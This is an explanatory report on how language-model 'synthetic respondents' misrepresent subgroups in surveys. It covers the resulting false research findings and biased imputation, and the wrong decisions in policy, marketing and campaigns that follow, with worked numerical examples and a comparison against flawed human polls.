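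The evidence fits two kinds of vulnerable group better than any list of specific groups. The first kind has opinions or experiences far from the answers a model gives by default, so its results depend heavily on the persona working. Poorer and less educated people may belong here. The second kind has a label that gives little information about how its members would answer the question, as with independents in an election. This reading is plausible, but no study has tested it by measuring in advance how far each group is from the default and how informative its label is. It suggests that a group with good results on one subject still needs to be checked on others.

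### Larger and newer models

Taday Morocho and colleagues' study offers modest evidence that these errors are not limited to old or small models. It compared Qwen3-4B with Llama-2-13B, which is older but has more than three times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). With personas, Qwen matched more answers overall, 39.8% against 36.6%, and did better for both White and Black respondents. But the gap between the two groups was about the same, at 3.9 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, a difference small enough to be chance.

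Morris and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a newer model generation. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 1,500 personas, with the same voting records and instructions to reason step by step. They also tested the original GPT-4o prompt, which had neither the voting records nor the instructions, and a GPT-5 version that added each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. A different setup was most accurate on each of the three questions. On Trump's approval rating, the original GPT-4o prompt did best and the GPT-5 version with the most information did worst. They report larger errors for subgroups than for totals but don't break these errors down by model, so it is unclear from the study whether accuracy varied less between groups with GPT-5.

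In the June 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, were about equally accurate. Combining GPT with Claude left the overall error essentially unchanged, so averaging two models is an unreliable remedy. Verasight thinks this suggests that different companies' models share many of their errors. That is compatible with Ratto's finding that models distort particular groups in different ways, because models can share errors in the total even when their errors for groups differ.

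Increasing the number of synthetic people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and the average error for parties stayed around 11. Asking the model to reason through the persona before answering helped more, cutting the overall error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt made the answers to most questions less accurate. The news summary included estimates of national opinion, and the synthetic respondents moved toward those estimates regardless of their profiles. Adding news to update a model can therefore erase the differences between people that the personas were supposed to create.

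Studies that compare model sizes also disagree about exaggeration and compression. Large subgroup errors remain in systems from late 2026, including Ratto's three leading models and the GPT-6 model in the Senate test.

Newer models may still be improving gradually. To measure this, someone would have to run several generations of a model on the same people and questions, with the same prompt, and publish the error for each group. Relevant human data may help more than a newer model. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, an off-the-shelf model passed four of six preregistered tests, while two models further trained on survey answers passed five and all six, respectively.

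## False findings in research

Researchers use synthetic respondents to compare groups and test hypotheses, so a model's error about one group can become a published result. Tigre and Souto cite a review in which 34% of the papers on language models and surveys used synthetic respondents, also called silicon samples.

### How a wrong answer becomes a significant result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether groups B and C from the earlier made-up example differ in their support for a measure. In reality, 60% of B and 30% of C support it. The researcher generates 5,000 synthetic members of each group, and the model puts support at 45% in B and 46% in C. When about half of each group says yes, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups of *n* people is

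*m* = 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n* + 0.25 / *n*)

With 5,000 people per group, the margin of error is 2 points. The researcher can therefore report, with apparent confidence, that the groups differ by no more than 3 points, when the real difference is 30. If a reviewer asks for a larger sample, the researcher can generate 50,000 members of each group, which cuts the margin to 0.6 points. C's one-point lead is now statistically significant, and the researcher concludes that C is more supportive.

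The margin of error covers only chance variation between samples, so it does not account for the model's errors. Biased human surveys have this problem too, but the cost of interviews keeps most of them small and their margins wide. Synthetic respondents cost almost nothing, so researchers can generate enough of them to get a narrow margin around a wrong estimate.

Wang and colleagues measured how often their eleven models would have led a researcher to a false conclusion. They looked at group differences of at least 5 points that were clear in the human data. For about 30% of these, the synthetic answers would have supported the claim that the groups differ by less than 5 points, compared with 8% for a regression given the same information. Some conclusions would also have been reversed. Among the real respondents, Americans of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin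 to consider American ancestry important for being "truly American", but six of the models showed the opposite.

### Effects that look too large

Psychologists often report a *standardized effect*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If managers score 4 points higher than other employees on some scale and the standard deviation within each group is 10, the effect size *d* is 0.4. If synthetic respondents reproduce both averages exactly but vary only half as much within each group, the standard deviation falls to 5 and *d* doubles to 0.8.

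If a synthetic pilot overstates an effect, researchers who use it to plan a human study will recruit too few people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, they need roughly 15.7/*d*² people per group, where *d* is the standardized effect size. That is 25 people per group if *d* is 0.8 and 98 if it is 0.4. If the pilot suggests 0.8 but the real effect is 0.4, a team that recruits 25 per group has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. The team will probably miss the effect and may abandon a correct hypothesis.

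### A psychometric audit

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of such errors. It is a psychometric audit, which tests whether answers to a questionnaire measure what they should and relate to each other as they do among real people. In spring 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about organizational change, their engagement at work and their own performance. Thirty-seven language models later answered the same questions in the role of 100 of these employees, using profiles that covered gender, age, education, role and workplace details. The main run, which also tested shorter and longer profiles, produced 18,500 questionnaires and cost about $136.

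The original study had found that employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and that more engaged employees rated their performance higher. Researchers multiply the strengths of these two links to get the *indirect effect* of attitudes on rated performance, here 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16.

| Test | Real employees | Synthetic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect of attitudes on performance | 0.16 | 0.42 (median model) |
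| Significant results among seven other chains | 0 | 2 (median model) |
| Effect of being a manager | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Effect of higher education | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Effect of gender | none detected | 0.06 |
| Variation in real performance ratings that a regression explains | 28% | worse than guessing the average |

The three demographic rows show average differences in answers, measured in human standard deviations. For real employees, these are differences between groups. For synthetic employees, they are how far answers moved when the researchers changed that one attribute in the prompt.

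Thirty-six of the 37 models got the direction of the main chain right, but most made it much too strong, and five made it four to seven times its real size. Models also produced chains that the human data did not support. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė pooled all the models' answers, four of the seven other chains became significant. The pooled sample was far larger than the human one, so the median model is a fairer comparison. For that model, two of the seven were significant, which is still well above the one in twenty expected by chance.

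The spread of synthetic answers to a typical question was about half the human spread (0.55 for questions on performance and 0.47 for engagement). This doesn't necessarily double every standardized effect, because researchers usually add up several questions to get a score. Synthetic answers to related questions correlate more strongly than people's do, which restores some of the spread in the total.

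Over-determination can create a false finding, as one survey question shows. Employees rated the statement "I don't like changes", and their profiles recorded how personally relevant they considered recent changes at their workplace. The correlation between the two averaged −0.72 among synthetic employees, compared with a weak −0.14 among real ones. A researcher relying on the synthetic data would have concluded that dislike of change comes mostly from seeing it as irrelevant.

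The last row of the table shows how well regressions trained on synthetic answers predicted real employees' performance from their attitudes and engagement. They usually failed, though for four language models they did as well as a regression trained on answers from people.

The evidence on demographic effects is milder than Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's warnings suggest. On average, the models did not exaggerate the effects of role or education, and the gender effect was tiny. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė correctly describe the gender effect as lacking human support, but a difference of 0.06 would be undetectable in a sample with only about 60 men. The human data also come from a single convenience sample, three-quarters of it women, during a COVID-19 lockdown.

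### Filling in missing answers

Participants often skip questions, and researchers fill the gaps with estimated answers so they can analyze the whole sample. This is called *imputation*, and language models can do it too.

An imputed answer can look perfectly reasonable and still distort the analysis. Suppose real support is 60% in one group and 30% in another of the same size, and a random half of each group skips the question. A program fills every gap with yes or no in the overall proportion, 45% yes. The total is still right, but support in the completed data is now 52.5% and 37.5%, and the difference has shrunk from 30 points to 15. In general, if a share *q* of the answers is imputed and the imputed group difference is *r* times the real one,

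difference in completed data = (1 − *q* + *qr*) × real difference

The program in the example ignored group membership, so *r* was 0. If *r* is 0.2, roughly the median in the data of Wang and colleagues, the difference in the completed data is 18 points. With a model that doubles group differences, it would be 45 points. In a fully synthetic survey, *q* is 1, so there are no real answers to reduce the error.

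Statisticians call this mismatch *uncongeniality*, a term Xiao-Li Meng introduced in 1994. It occurs when the method used to fill in missing data omits or distorts a relationship that the later analysis is meant to measure. *Multiple Imputation* (2018), a review of the field, explains that imputed values are wrongly independent of any variable the imputer left out. The risk is greatest when one team fills in the data and others analyze them, because the first team can't foresee every comparison. *Appropriate inclusion of interactions was needed to avoid bias in multiple imputation* extends the point to cases where the relationship between two variables depends on a third. For example, testing whether income affects opinions more in one group than in another requires an imputation method that allows for that difference.

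The usual advice for conventional methods is to include the relevant variable. That may not be enough for a language model, because its output can still misrepresent how a person's religion or race relates to their answer even when the prompt includes that trait.

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested the consequences on 140 questions from 14 Pew surveys. For each question, they took 500 respondents, deleted half the answers, and had a model fill them in from a prompt that included political ideology. They then estimated how strongly the opinion was related to ideology. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time.

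| Method | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Two language models, persona only | 60–78% |
| Better language model, with 100 similar respondents as examples | 88–91% |
| Standard statistical imputation | 88–96% |
| Discarding people with missing answers | 89–96% |

The ranges cover different patterns of missing answers. When given only a persona, the models did worse than the method of ignoring everyone who had skipped the question. Even with examples, accuracy depended on the subject. It was lowest in the surveys on race and on gender and leadership, where the share fell as low as 76% for the better model and 50% for the other. The standard method never fell below 86% on any of the 14 surveys.

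Holtdirk and colleagues also found that the usual accuracy scores were a poor guide to which method would support a sound analysis. One statistical method scored best or nearly best at predicting individual answers, yet its intervals contained the true value only 73–85% of the time. Always choosing the most likely answer gives a method a good prediction score but removes the variation that the later analysis depends on.

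### Choosing settings until a result appears

A synthetic sample depends on the model, its temperature, the wording of the prompt and the details in the persona. James Bisbee and colleagues raised this problem early, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). Suchecki and Florès summarize the study as finding that synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the prompt's wording and the date of the run. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė add that average synthetic answers could match people's even when the estimated effects of personal characteristics did not.

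Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much the results of simulating respondents depend on the settings researchers choose. In the human data, 85 people had completed a scale on whether the world is just and another on their gut feelings toward Black and White Americans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins then simulated the same 85 people with 252 defensible combinations of settings.

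The synthetic correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. In a sample of 85, a correlation beyond about ±0.21 is statistically significant, so a researcher could have published a significant result in either direction. Small changes to the setup could change the result. With GPT-3.5, a full demographic profile and a temperature of 1, one combination gave 0.24, which was almost exactly right. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gave 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18.

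Part of the apparent inaccuracy comes from the small human sample. When Cummins split the 85 people in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and a synthetic correlation typically differed from that of a half by 0.26. But the small sample can't explain why the settings produced different correlations from each other, since they all imitated the same people. Random word choice can't explain it either, because the range was just as wide among settings with a temperature of zero.

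Cummins found the same instability in a well-known result. One study in *Out of One, Many* found a correlation of 0.72 between the patterns of relationships among survey answers in synthetic and human data. When Cummins used other models and prompts on a subset of the same respondents, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Researchers who work with people can also try many analyses and report the one that succeeds. But they are mostly exploiting chance, which has less influence in larger samples. With a synthetic sample, changing the prompt can change the value that the estimate converges on, and a larger sample only makes that value look more certain. Comparing subgroups adds choices, such as which attributes to include and which groups to report. Cummins measured the range of results researchers could get, but not how often they take advantage of it.

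Honest researchers can be misled too. Cummins chose the settings that worked best on half of the 85 people, with an error of 0.003, but the same settings had an error of 0.381 on the other half. In a similar test with the larger election survey, performance fell much less, from a correlation of 0.88 in the first half to 0.80 in the second. Choosing the settings that produce the most lifelike answers is also unreliable. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak relationship between how realistic simulated answers were and how accurately they predicted the effects of experiments. Choosing models or prompts for realism could even make the predictions worse.

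### Predicted harms

Researchers have measured the errors covered so far against human data. Other consequences, such as the underpowered follow-up study described earlier, are plausible inferences from those errors, not documented cases.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that developers could certify a system as unbiased after testing it on synthetic people. Suppose a bank tests an automated complaints service on synthetic customers. If the synthetic older customers describe their problems much as the younger ones do, the service will appear to treat both equally, even if it often misunderstands real older customers. A fair system could also fail a test because the synthetic data contained a group difference that doesn't exist among real people.

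Subgroup errors can also go unnoticed when researchers use a language model to pretest a questionnaire. Survey designers have limited space, so they drop questions that seem unlikely to reveal anything. If a model wrongly gives Catholics and atheists the same opinion, the designers may drop the question that would have shown that the two groups disagree. The human survey then can't correct the mistake, because nobody was asked. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that simulations could rank draft questions fairly well, but it did not test whether designers who use the rankings choose better questions, or whether simulations detect wording that people misunderstand. A model that reads difficult text easily may well overlook phrases that confuse people with little schooling.

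Synthetic answers could also end up in the text that trains later models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė predict that if people republish these answers as human data, new models will learn the old models' errors, and the benchmarks that could reveal those errors will also be contaminated. If a share *f* of a benchmark's supposedly human answers came from the model being tested, the measured error would be (1 − *f*) times the real one. With a quarter of the answers synthetic, a 16-point error would look like 12. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė do not estimate how much synthetic survey data is in circulation. Clear labels would reduce the problem.

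### The case for exploratory use

Synthetic respondents have been better at predicting the average results of experiments. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples. Cummins reports that the predicted and actual sizes of 476 effects correlated at 0.85, and that the model did at least as well as human forecasters. The predicted effects were generally too large and needed scaling down.

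An experiment with simulated respondents can give the right result despite errors that would make a poll wrong. Suppose a message raises real support in group C from 30% to 35%, and the model estimates 46% without the message and 51% with it. Both estimates are 16 points too high, but the estimated effect of 5 points is correct because the errors are equal and cancel. If the model's error for a group differs with and without the message, the estimated effect for that group is wrong, although the average across groups may still look right if errors in other groups offset it.

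Results for more complicated effects fit this explanation. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46–63% of the interactions. A main effect is a treatment's average effect, while an interaction means the effect depends on another factor, such as the participant's group. GPT-4 also tended to produce larger effects than people did, sometimes found significant effects where the original study had found none, and was less reliable on topics such as race and gender.

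For these reasons, most defenders of simulation recommend it as a preliminary step. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using it to find the most promising of many interventions, without relying on predicted effect sizes, and to decide which published findings most need replication with people. Suchecki and Florès support using it to explore the direction of effects and to compare broad segments of a population, but not to study differences within a segment. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also accept pilots that test only the direction of an effect, but they advise against using synthetic data to calculate sample sizes.

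These results call for some caution even about the direction of effects. Nearly every model got the main chain right, but that chain was already known to exist, whereas researchers usually run a pilot because they don't know whether there is an effect. The median model also found two chains that the human data did not support.

A human study will usually expose such a false lead, though it takes some time and money. It can't recover an idea that the team discarded because the simulation showed no effect. Ideas that work only in a group the model simulates inaccurately are especially likely to be lost this way. The team could estimate how often this happens by including a few randomly chosen discarded ideas in the human study.

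## Wrong decisions in policy, marketing and campaigns

A false finding in a journal may do little damage if a later study corrects it. A health department or an election campaign acts on its findings, and it may have spent its budget or lost the election before anyone notices a mistake. The argument that subgroup errors cause this kind of harm has four premises:

1. A decision depends on a group's answer or on the difference between groups.
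2. The synthetic estimate of that answer or difference is wrong.
3. No check reveals the error before someone acts on it.
4. The cost falls on people whom nobody asked.

Some uses of synthetic respondents meet all four conditions, but many don't.

### When a group error changes a decision

Many decisions depend only on a total. A company deciding how much of a product to make needs to know only overall demand, so errors for different groups of customers don't matter if they cancel out. Other decisions depend only on a ranking of options. If a model overstates older customers' interest in every toothpaste by 15 points, it still ranks the toothpastes correctly for them.

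When a decision depends on a group, an error in the estimate for that group matters only if it changes the decision, so a small error near the decision threshold can do more harm than a large one far from it. Suppose a council will open a service in a district if more than half of the residents want it. Real support is 60% but the synthetic estimate is 45%, so the council wrongly decides against it. If the threshold had been 30% or 70%, the same 15-point error would have made no difference.

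The consequences also depend on the type of error. If the model doubles every difference between groups, a team looking for the most supportive group will still pick the right one, but may give it too much of the budget. If the model compresses the differences, the team may conclude that it doesn't need to target anyone. If the model reverses them, the team will target the wrong group.

How often the estimates are wrong depends on the task. The digital twins that Tigre and Souto examined reproduced group differences in grocery purchases well, but politics looks harder. The opinion piece *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026) cites a comparison with a US election survey in which 48% of the relationships estimated from synthetic answers differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. In Verasight's Senate test, the errors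 were largest for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, groups that campaigns often most want to persuade or mobilize.

The same opinion piece argues that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones, which would be fairly harmless because campaign staff would reject them. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) gives a similar warning about political microtargeting (tailoring messages to narrow groups). It found that when researchers have little data on the people they simulate, the results for a group can look plausible but differ substantially from the group's real opinions.

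Some organizations can catch an error soon after acting. An online shop, for example, can show an offer to a few hundred customers in every group and compare sales within days. This doesn't work if the decision also determines who provides feedback, since a campaign that canvasses only its chosen group learns nothing about the voters it skipped.

Wrong decisions may also harm whoever relied on the synthetic data. Key (2026) points out in *It's kind of like magic* that companies and campaigns suffer the consequences of their own failed products and lost elections, while a government's use of the method is more troubling. Companies and campaigns therefore have a reason to check the data, though their mistakes also affect shoppers who lose a product they liked and voters whom no canvasser visits. People who depend on a public service usually can't go elsewhere.

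### How often a model picks the wrong group

Chen and colleagues estimated how subgroup errors would affect a common marketing decision, choosing which segment of a population to target. For each survey question and demographic attribute, they calculated the share of every segment that answered at the high end of the scale. They did this for real people and for each model, then compared the results in four ways.

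| Measure | Calculation | Result for the earlier groups A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Gap inflation | Model's gap between its highest and lowest segments, divided by the human gap | 7 / 30 = 0.23 |
| Wrong target | Whether the model's highest segment differs from the human one | Yes: A instead of B |
| Targeting cost | Real share in the true highest segment minus real share in the segment the model picked | 60 − 50 = 10 points |
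| Invented split | Whether the human gap is at most 10 points and the model's is at least 25 | No |

In the made-up example, real support was 50%, 60% and 30%, and synthetic support was 52%, 45% and 46%. The model shrank the gap there. In Chen and colleagues' data, models usually widened it:

| Result | US survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap inflation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
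| Median gap inflation, range across models | 1.3–4.1 times | 2.0–4.7 times |
| Wrong target, Sonnet | 50% of cases | 72% of cases |
| Invented splits, Sonnet | – | 28% of cases |
| Invented splits, highest rate (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 70B) | – | 41% of cases |

The Sonnet figures come from prompts that asked for a single answer. Chen and colleagues summarize the inflation as two- to fourfold. They conclude that a team relying on the models would divide a population into too many segments and target those the models had caricatured.

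These rates probably overstate the models' errors, because the simulated samples had only about 100 people per question. Suppose a perfect model answers for 100 people spread evenly over seven political categories, and the true rate of agreement with a statement is 50% in every category. Each category has about 14 simulated members, so the share who agree varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The highest and lowest of seven such shares are 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, or about 36 points, so the perfect model would appear to have invented a split. Chen and colleagues ran every persona twice, which would reduce this chance gap to about 25 points at best. In the international survey, about 91 simulated people per question represented 63 countries, so a typical country had one or two.

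The wrong-target rates also need to be compared with random guessing, which would be wrong half the time between men and women and 86% of the time among seven political categories. Some wrong choices also make little difference. Real confidence in banks varies so little across political categories that even the worst target would be only 11 points below the best.

Chance can't explain the most extreme cases. For example, Sonnet's answers show a 74-point gap between education levels on whether government should provide for people, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 86 points. A policy team that trusted this result would plan for a conflict between people with different levels of education that hardly exists.

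Chen and colleagues add that errors that always exaggerate differences won't average out over many decisions. That follows for their data, but the models Wang, Shan and Ku tested mostly shrank differences. A team using those models would more often overlook a group that needed separate attention.

### A hypothetical screening campaign

In a hypothetical case, a regional health department mails home tests for bowel cancer and knows from its records that 30% go unused. It wants to send health workers to the homes of reluctant people but can afford to visit only 20,000. It uses a synthetic sample to predict which of three groups, each with 20,000 members, is least likely to use the test.

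| Group | Would not use the test (real) | Would not use the test (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 20% | 40% |
| Workers on low incomes | 45% | 28% |
| Other workers | 25% | 22% |
| Everyone | 30% | 30% |

The synthetic total matches the department's records, so staff trust the breakdown and visit the retired people. Suppose a visit persuades a quarter of those who would otherwise not use the test. The retired group contains 4,000 such people, so the visits persuade 1,000. There are 9,000 among workers on low incomes, so visiting them instead would have persuaded 2,250. Because of the error, 1,250 fewer people use the test, and some of them may have a cancer that doctors could have found early.

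Use of the test among retired people rises from 80% to 85%, which looks like a success. If the department's records don't include income, it might never notice that use among low-income workers is still 55%.

A phone survey of 100 people in each group would probably have prevented the mistake. The real difference between retired people and low-income workers is 25 points, and the margin of error for that comparison would be about 12.5 points. A survey this small couldn't measure either group precisely, but the department only needed to know which group was more reluctant.

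### Deployments and documented errors

Campaigns, advocacy groups and people in government already use synthetic respondents, but there appears to be no public record of a harmful decision being traced to a subgroup error in the synthetic answers.

The best-documented deployment is the *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) from Heartland Forward, a US policy organization. It used figures from Aaru, a company that simulates populations, to show public support for measures against maternal deaths. The poll reported that 78.8% of Americans support more federal funding. It also reported that 51.1% of Black respondents were "extremely concerned", compared with 28.8% of White respondents, and that this share was 14.9 points higher among women than men. In the poll's rural results, 67.7% of respondents had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth or knew someone who had.

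The document explains that Aaru simulates individuals from demographic and behavioral data. But Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* describes how the news site Axios first reported results from it without mentioning the simulation, and later added an editor's note. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) identifies a second synthetic "poll" that another organization released in the same week. FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls into averages, excludes all such results. One reason is that averaging partly cancels out the errors in independent human polls, but would not cancel out errors that synthetic polls may share.

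Heartland Forward's key findings include no human answers to the same questions, so readers can't tell whether the racial gap is too large, too small or about right. The rural figure is the most worrying, because it describes events in people's lives. A health agency could reasonably use such a number to decide where to send midwives, though there is no sign that any agency has done so.

Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists use Aaru to poll simulated voters in a particular area and predict reactions to advertisements. They also use MiroFish, another simulation platform, to forecast how events such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. Democrats have adopted AI more slowly. The strategists who praised Aaru said it reproduced the make-up of a local electorate well, but a simulation can have the right mix of voters and still get some groups'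 answers wrong.

In Britain, Key describes a tool that the opinion research company Prime Radiant is developing for a mayoral election, which would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. No ordinary survey has enough respondents to check a simulation of a single street. Key also cites a 2025 report that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But Prime Radiant's co-founder told Key that policymakers have "very little appetite" for synthetic data because it lacks credibility.

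During the 2024 UK election, the polling company Ipsos published *Marginal Moments*, a trial of AI personas. After reading local candidates' statements, four of five personas switched to a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred. A campaign that relied on this result would spend heavily on candidate leaflets. Ipsos said the personas were most useful for early creative work and for illustrating segments.

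A related incident shows that a false poll can escape some checks. In August 2026, the firm Median Strategies published results showing Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and her campaign shared them. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the firm admitted days later that it had made them up. Major poll aggregators had already left the results out, partly because the firm hadn't disclosed basic facts about itself. Nothing shows that a language model produced the numbers or that they led to a bad decision, so this is not a case of subgroup miscalibration.

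The lack of traced harm is weak evidence that none has occurred. In *AI polls are fake polls*, the Democratic pollster John Hagner says that if campaigns are using the method, they are "keeping it incredibly quiet". To trace harm, even an investigator with full access would need to know what the group really thought and what the campaign would have done without the synthetic answers. But harm may be rare so far, perhaps because organizations use synthetic answers mainly for small decisions or alongside other evidence.

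### Simulated focus groups

Campaigns also want to know how people argue about an issue, which they usually learn from focus groups. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guidance on simulating these groups. It recommends that a party first decide what the focus group is for.

If the party wants to learn how voters form opinions and identities in conversation, Novelli and colleagues advise against simulation, whatever the level of risk. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned personas and suppress minority viewpoints. Suppose two of eight real participants would object that a housing plan ignores disabled tenants. If the simulation leaves out that objection, the party may not discover it until the plan is public.

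If a political party only wants to compare messages or test a plan against different scenarios, whether it should use a simulation depends on how much damage a wrong result could do and how firmly the simulation rests on data about real voters. A generic chatbot persona may be acceptable for internal brainstorming. As the risk rises, the simulation needs better data, and for the most consequential decisions the party should use it only to choose what to test with people. In an interview with Karpas, Novelli gives entering a political alliance as an example of a high-risk decision.

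Human focus groups are in some respects a weak standard for judging simulations. They typically have six to ten participants, one or two people can dominate the discussion, and others may hide unpopular views. Retired people, students and others with flexible schedules are more likely to attend. But cheap simulations could make another existing problem worse. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction of a party commissions simulations until one supports its position. Their advice is based on known weaknesses of the technology, not on evidence that parties which follow it make better decisions.

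### The harm of being misrepresented

In the screening example, the harm is material because people miss a medical test. A group can also suffer when others attribute views to it that it doesn't hold, even if no decision follows. For example, GPT-4's imitation of a person with impaired vision brought up not seeing the border clearly. Nobody lost money or care as a result, but a reader would have come away with a foolish idea of what such people think about immigration.

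This harm requires an error, but a separate complaint applies even when the numbers are accurate. FiftyPlusOne argues that a poll is a way of talking to people, and cites the political scientist Sidney Verba's view that surveys come close to giving everyone an equal chance to participate. If 51.1% of Black Americans are extremely concerned about maternal deaths, Heartland Forward's figure is accurate, but it is still a prediction presented as their testimony.

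A random sample of 1,000 people gives every member of the population a chance of selection, even though it leaves out nearly everyone, and the people selected can say something the researchers did not expect. This matters more for a public consultation than for a test of a product such as toothpaste. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that policy often gets its legitimacy from giving a voice to those it affects most, and that convenient simulations could gradually replace such consultation.

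Misrepresentation can also cause material harm. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that political leaders might get their picture of the public from AI and then repeat it back to the public. If a synthetic survey wrongly shows that voters' trust in banks differs by party, politicians may start to treat trust in banks as a partisan issue, and voters may follow. This prediction would be hard to test because opinions also change for many other reasons.

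### Human polls misstate groups too

Synthetic respondents should be compared with the surveys people actually use, and some of those are poor. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) examined a Pew survey of 11,114 US adults who had signed up to answer questions for rewards. The survey asked whether they had visited the International Space Station, used an invented social network called Fizzypress, received payments from a long-defunct agency or served on a rare type of icebreaker. Eighteen percent answered yes to at least one question.

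Such "bogus respondents" try to finish quickly and collect the reward, and they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In an earlier Pew study, the average error for these two groups was nearly twice that for the general population. A total can also hide this kind of subgroup error. For the 2024 presidential vote, the unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, exactly right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Removing people who failed the trap questions gave Harris a 3-point lead. Genuine respondents in the sample leaned too far toward Harris, and bogus ones had largely canceled out that error by claiming to have voted for the winner.

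Human surveys have ways to find and reduce the problem. The trap questions cut the share of people who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%, and from 13% to at most 2% among Hispanic respondents. But matching respondents to voter records made the data slightly worse, because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their names. Surveys that recruit by random sampling, such as Pew's panel, are generally immune to bogus respondents, although they have other problems. A synthetic sample has no honest members to keep after screening, because the same model produces all the answers.

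*AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on research that gave the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK, through seven online sampling services, and to simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin. Voting intention differed by up to 20 points between the human samples, and the synthetic results fell within the human range on most questions. Electric Twin funded the study, and both of the study's authors hold shares in the company.

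Human samples vary enough that a cheap online panel can't be assumed to be accurate. But when human results are 20 points apart, a synthetic estimate can fall between them and still be far from the real figure. The comparison also looked at whole samples, which could match even if their subgroups differed. Weighting the human samples to the same demographic mix removed more than 80% of the differences between them, so most of the variation came from who had answered. Weighting can't correct a model's wrong answers in the same way.

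### When the alternative is no data

The strongest practical argument for synthetic respondents is that they could stand in for groups that nobody can afford to survey. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center gives the example of married men of retirement age in rural Illinois who have no college degree and lost a job in the last recession. A conventional poll would include very few of them. The essay suggests that an AI would often predict their answers at least as well as a human political expert, though it doesn't claim that the predictions would be accurate.

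An estimate is useful only if it leads to a better decision than people would make without it. In the hypothetical screening campaign, if the department had ignored the synthetic survey and divided its 20,000 visits equally among the three groups, it would have reached 6,000 reluctant people and persuaded 1,500, instead of 1,000. Ratto's results suggest a realistic danger that synthetic data will be worse than no data on the groups, since three leading models were less accurate about groups than a rule that gave every group the survey's average.

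However, officials without data don't always divide things equally among groups. They may rely on their own stereotypes, and a model could well be less wrong than they are. A useful test would be to have officials estimate each group's answers before they see the synthetic ones, then compare both with a small human survey.

Complete ignorance is also rarer than the argument implies. A department that can't afford a large survey may still have clinic records, local staff who know the area or enough money for a few dozen interviews. A charity with none of these might reasonably use synthetic answers to decide which neighborhood to visit first, since it can change its plans after talking to the people there. It would have much less reason to use them to decide which neighborhood's clinic to close, because a closure is harder to reverse.

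## How subgroup errors spread when simulated agents interact

In a synthetic survey, an error about one group affects only that group's results and, in proportion to its size, the overall results. Simulated agents respond to each other, so an error about one group can also change what members of other groups do. For example, if agents in a small group refuse to pass on a message that the real people would pass on, agents in other groups may never receive it.

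Social scientists studied such effects long before language models existed, using *agent-based models*, which are computer models of a society in which many individuals follow rules and react to one another. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households move away when too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. Even if every household would be happy on a fairly mixed street, their moves can leave the whole town segregated. We therefore can't predict what the town will look like just from what the average household wants.

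### How ten people can stop a protest

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives a simple example of how one person's behavior can spread through a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

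Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the exact condition. Everyone joins only if, for every number *L* from 0 to 99,

number of people with a threshold of *L* or less > *L*

The protest stops growing at the lowest *L* for which this is false.

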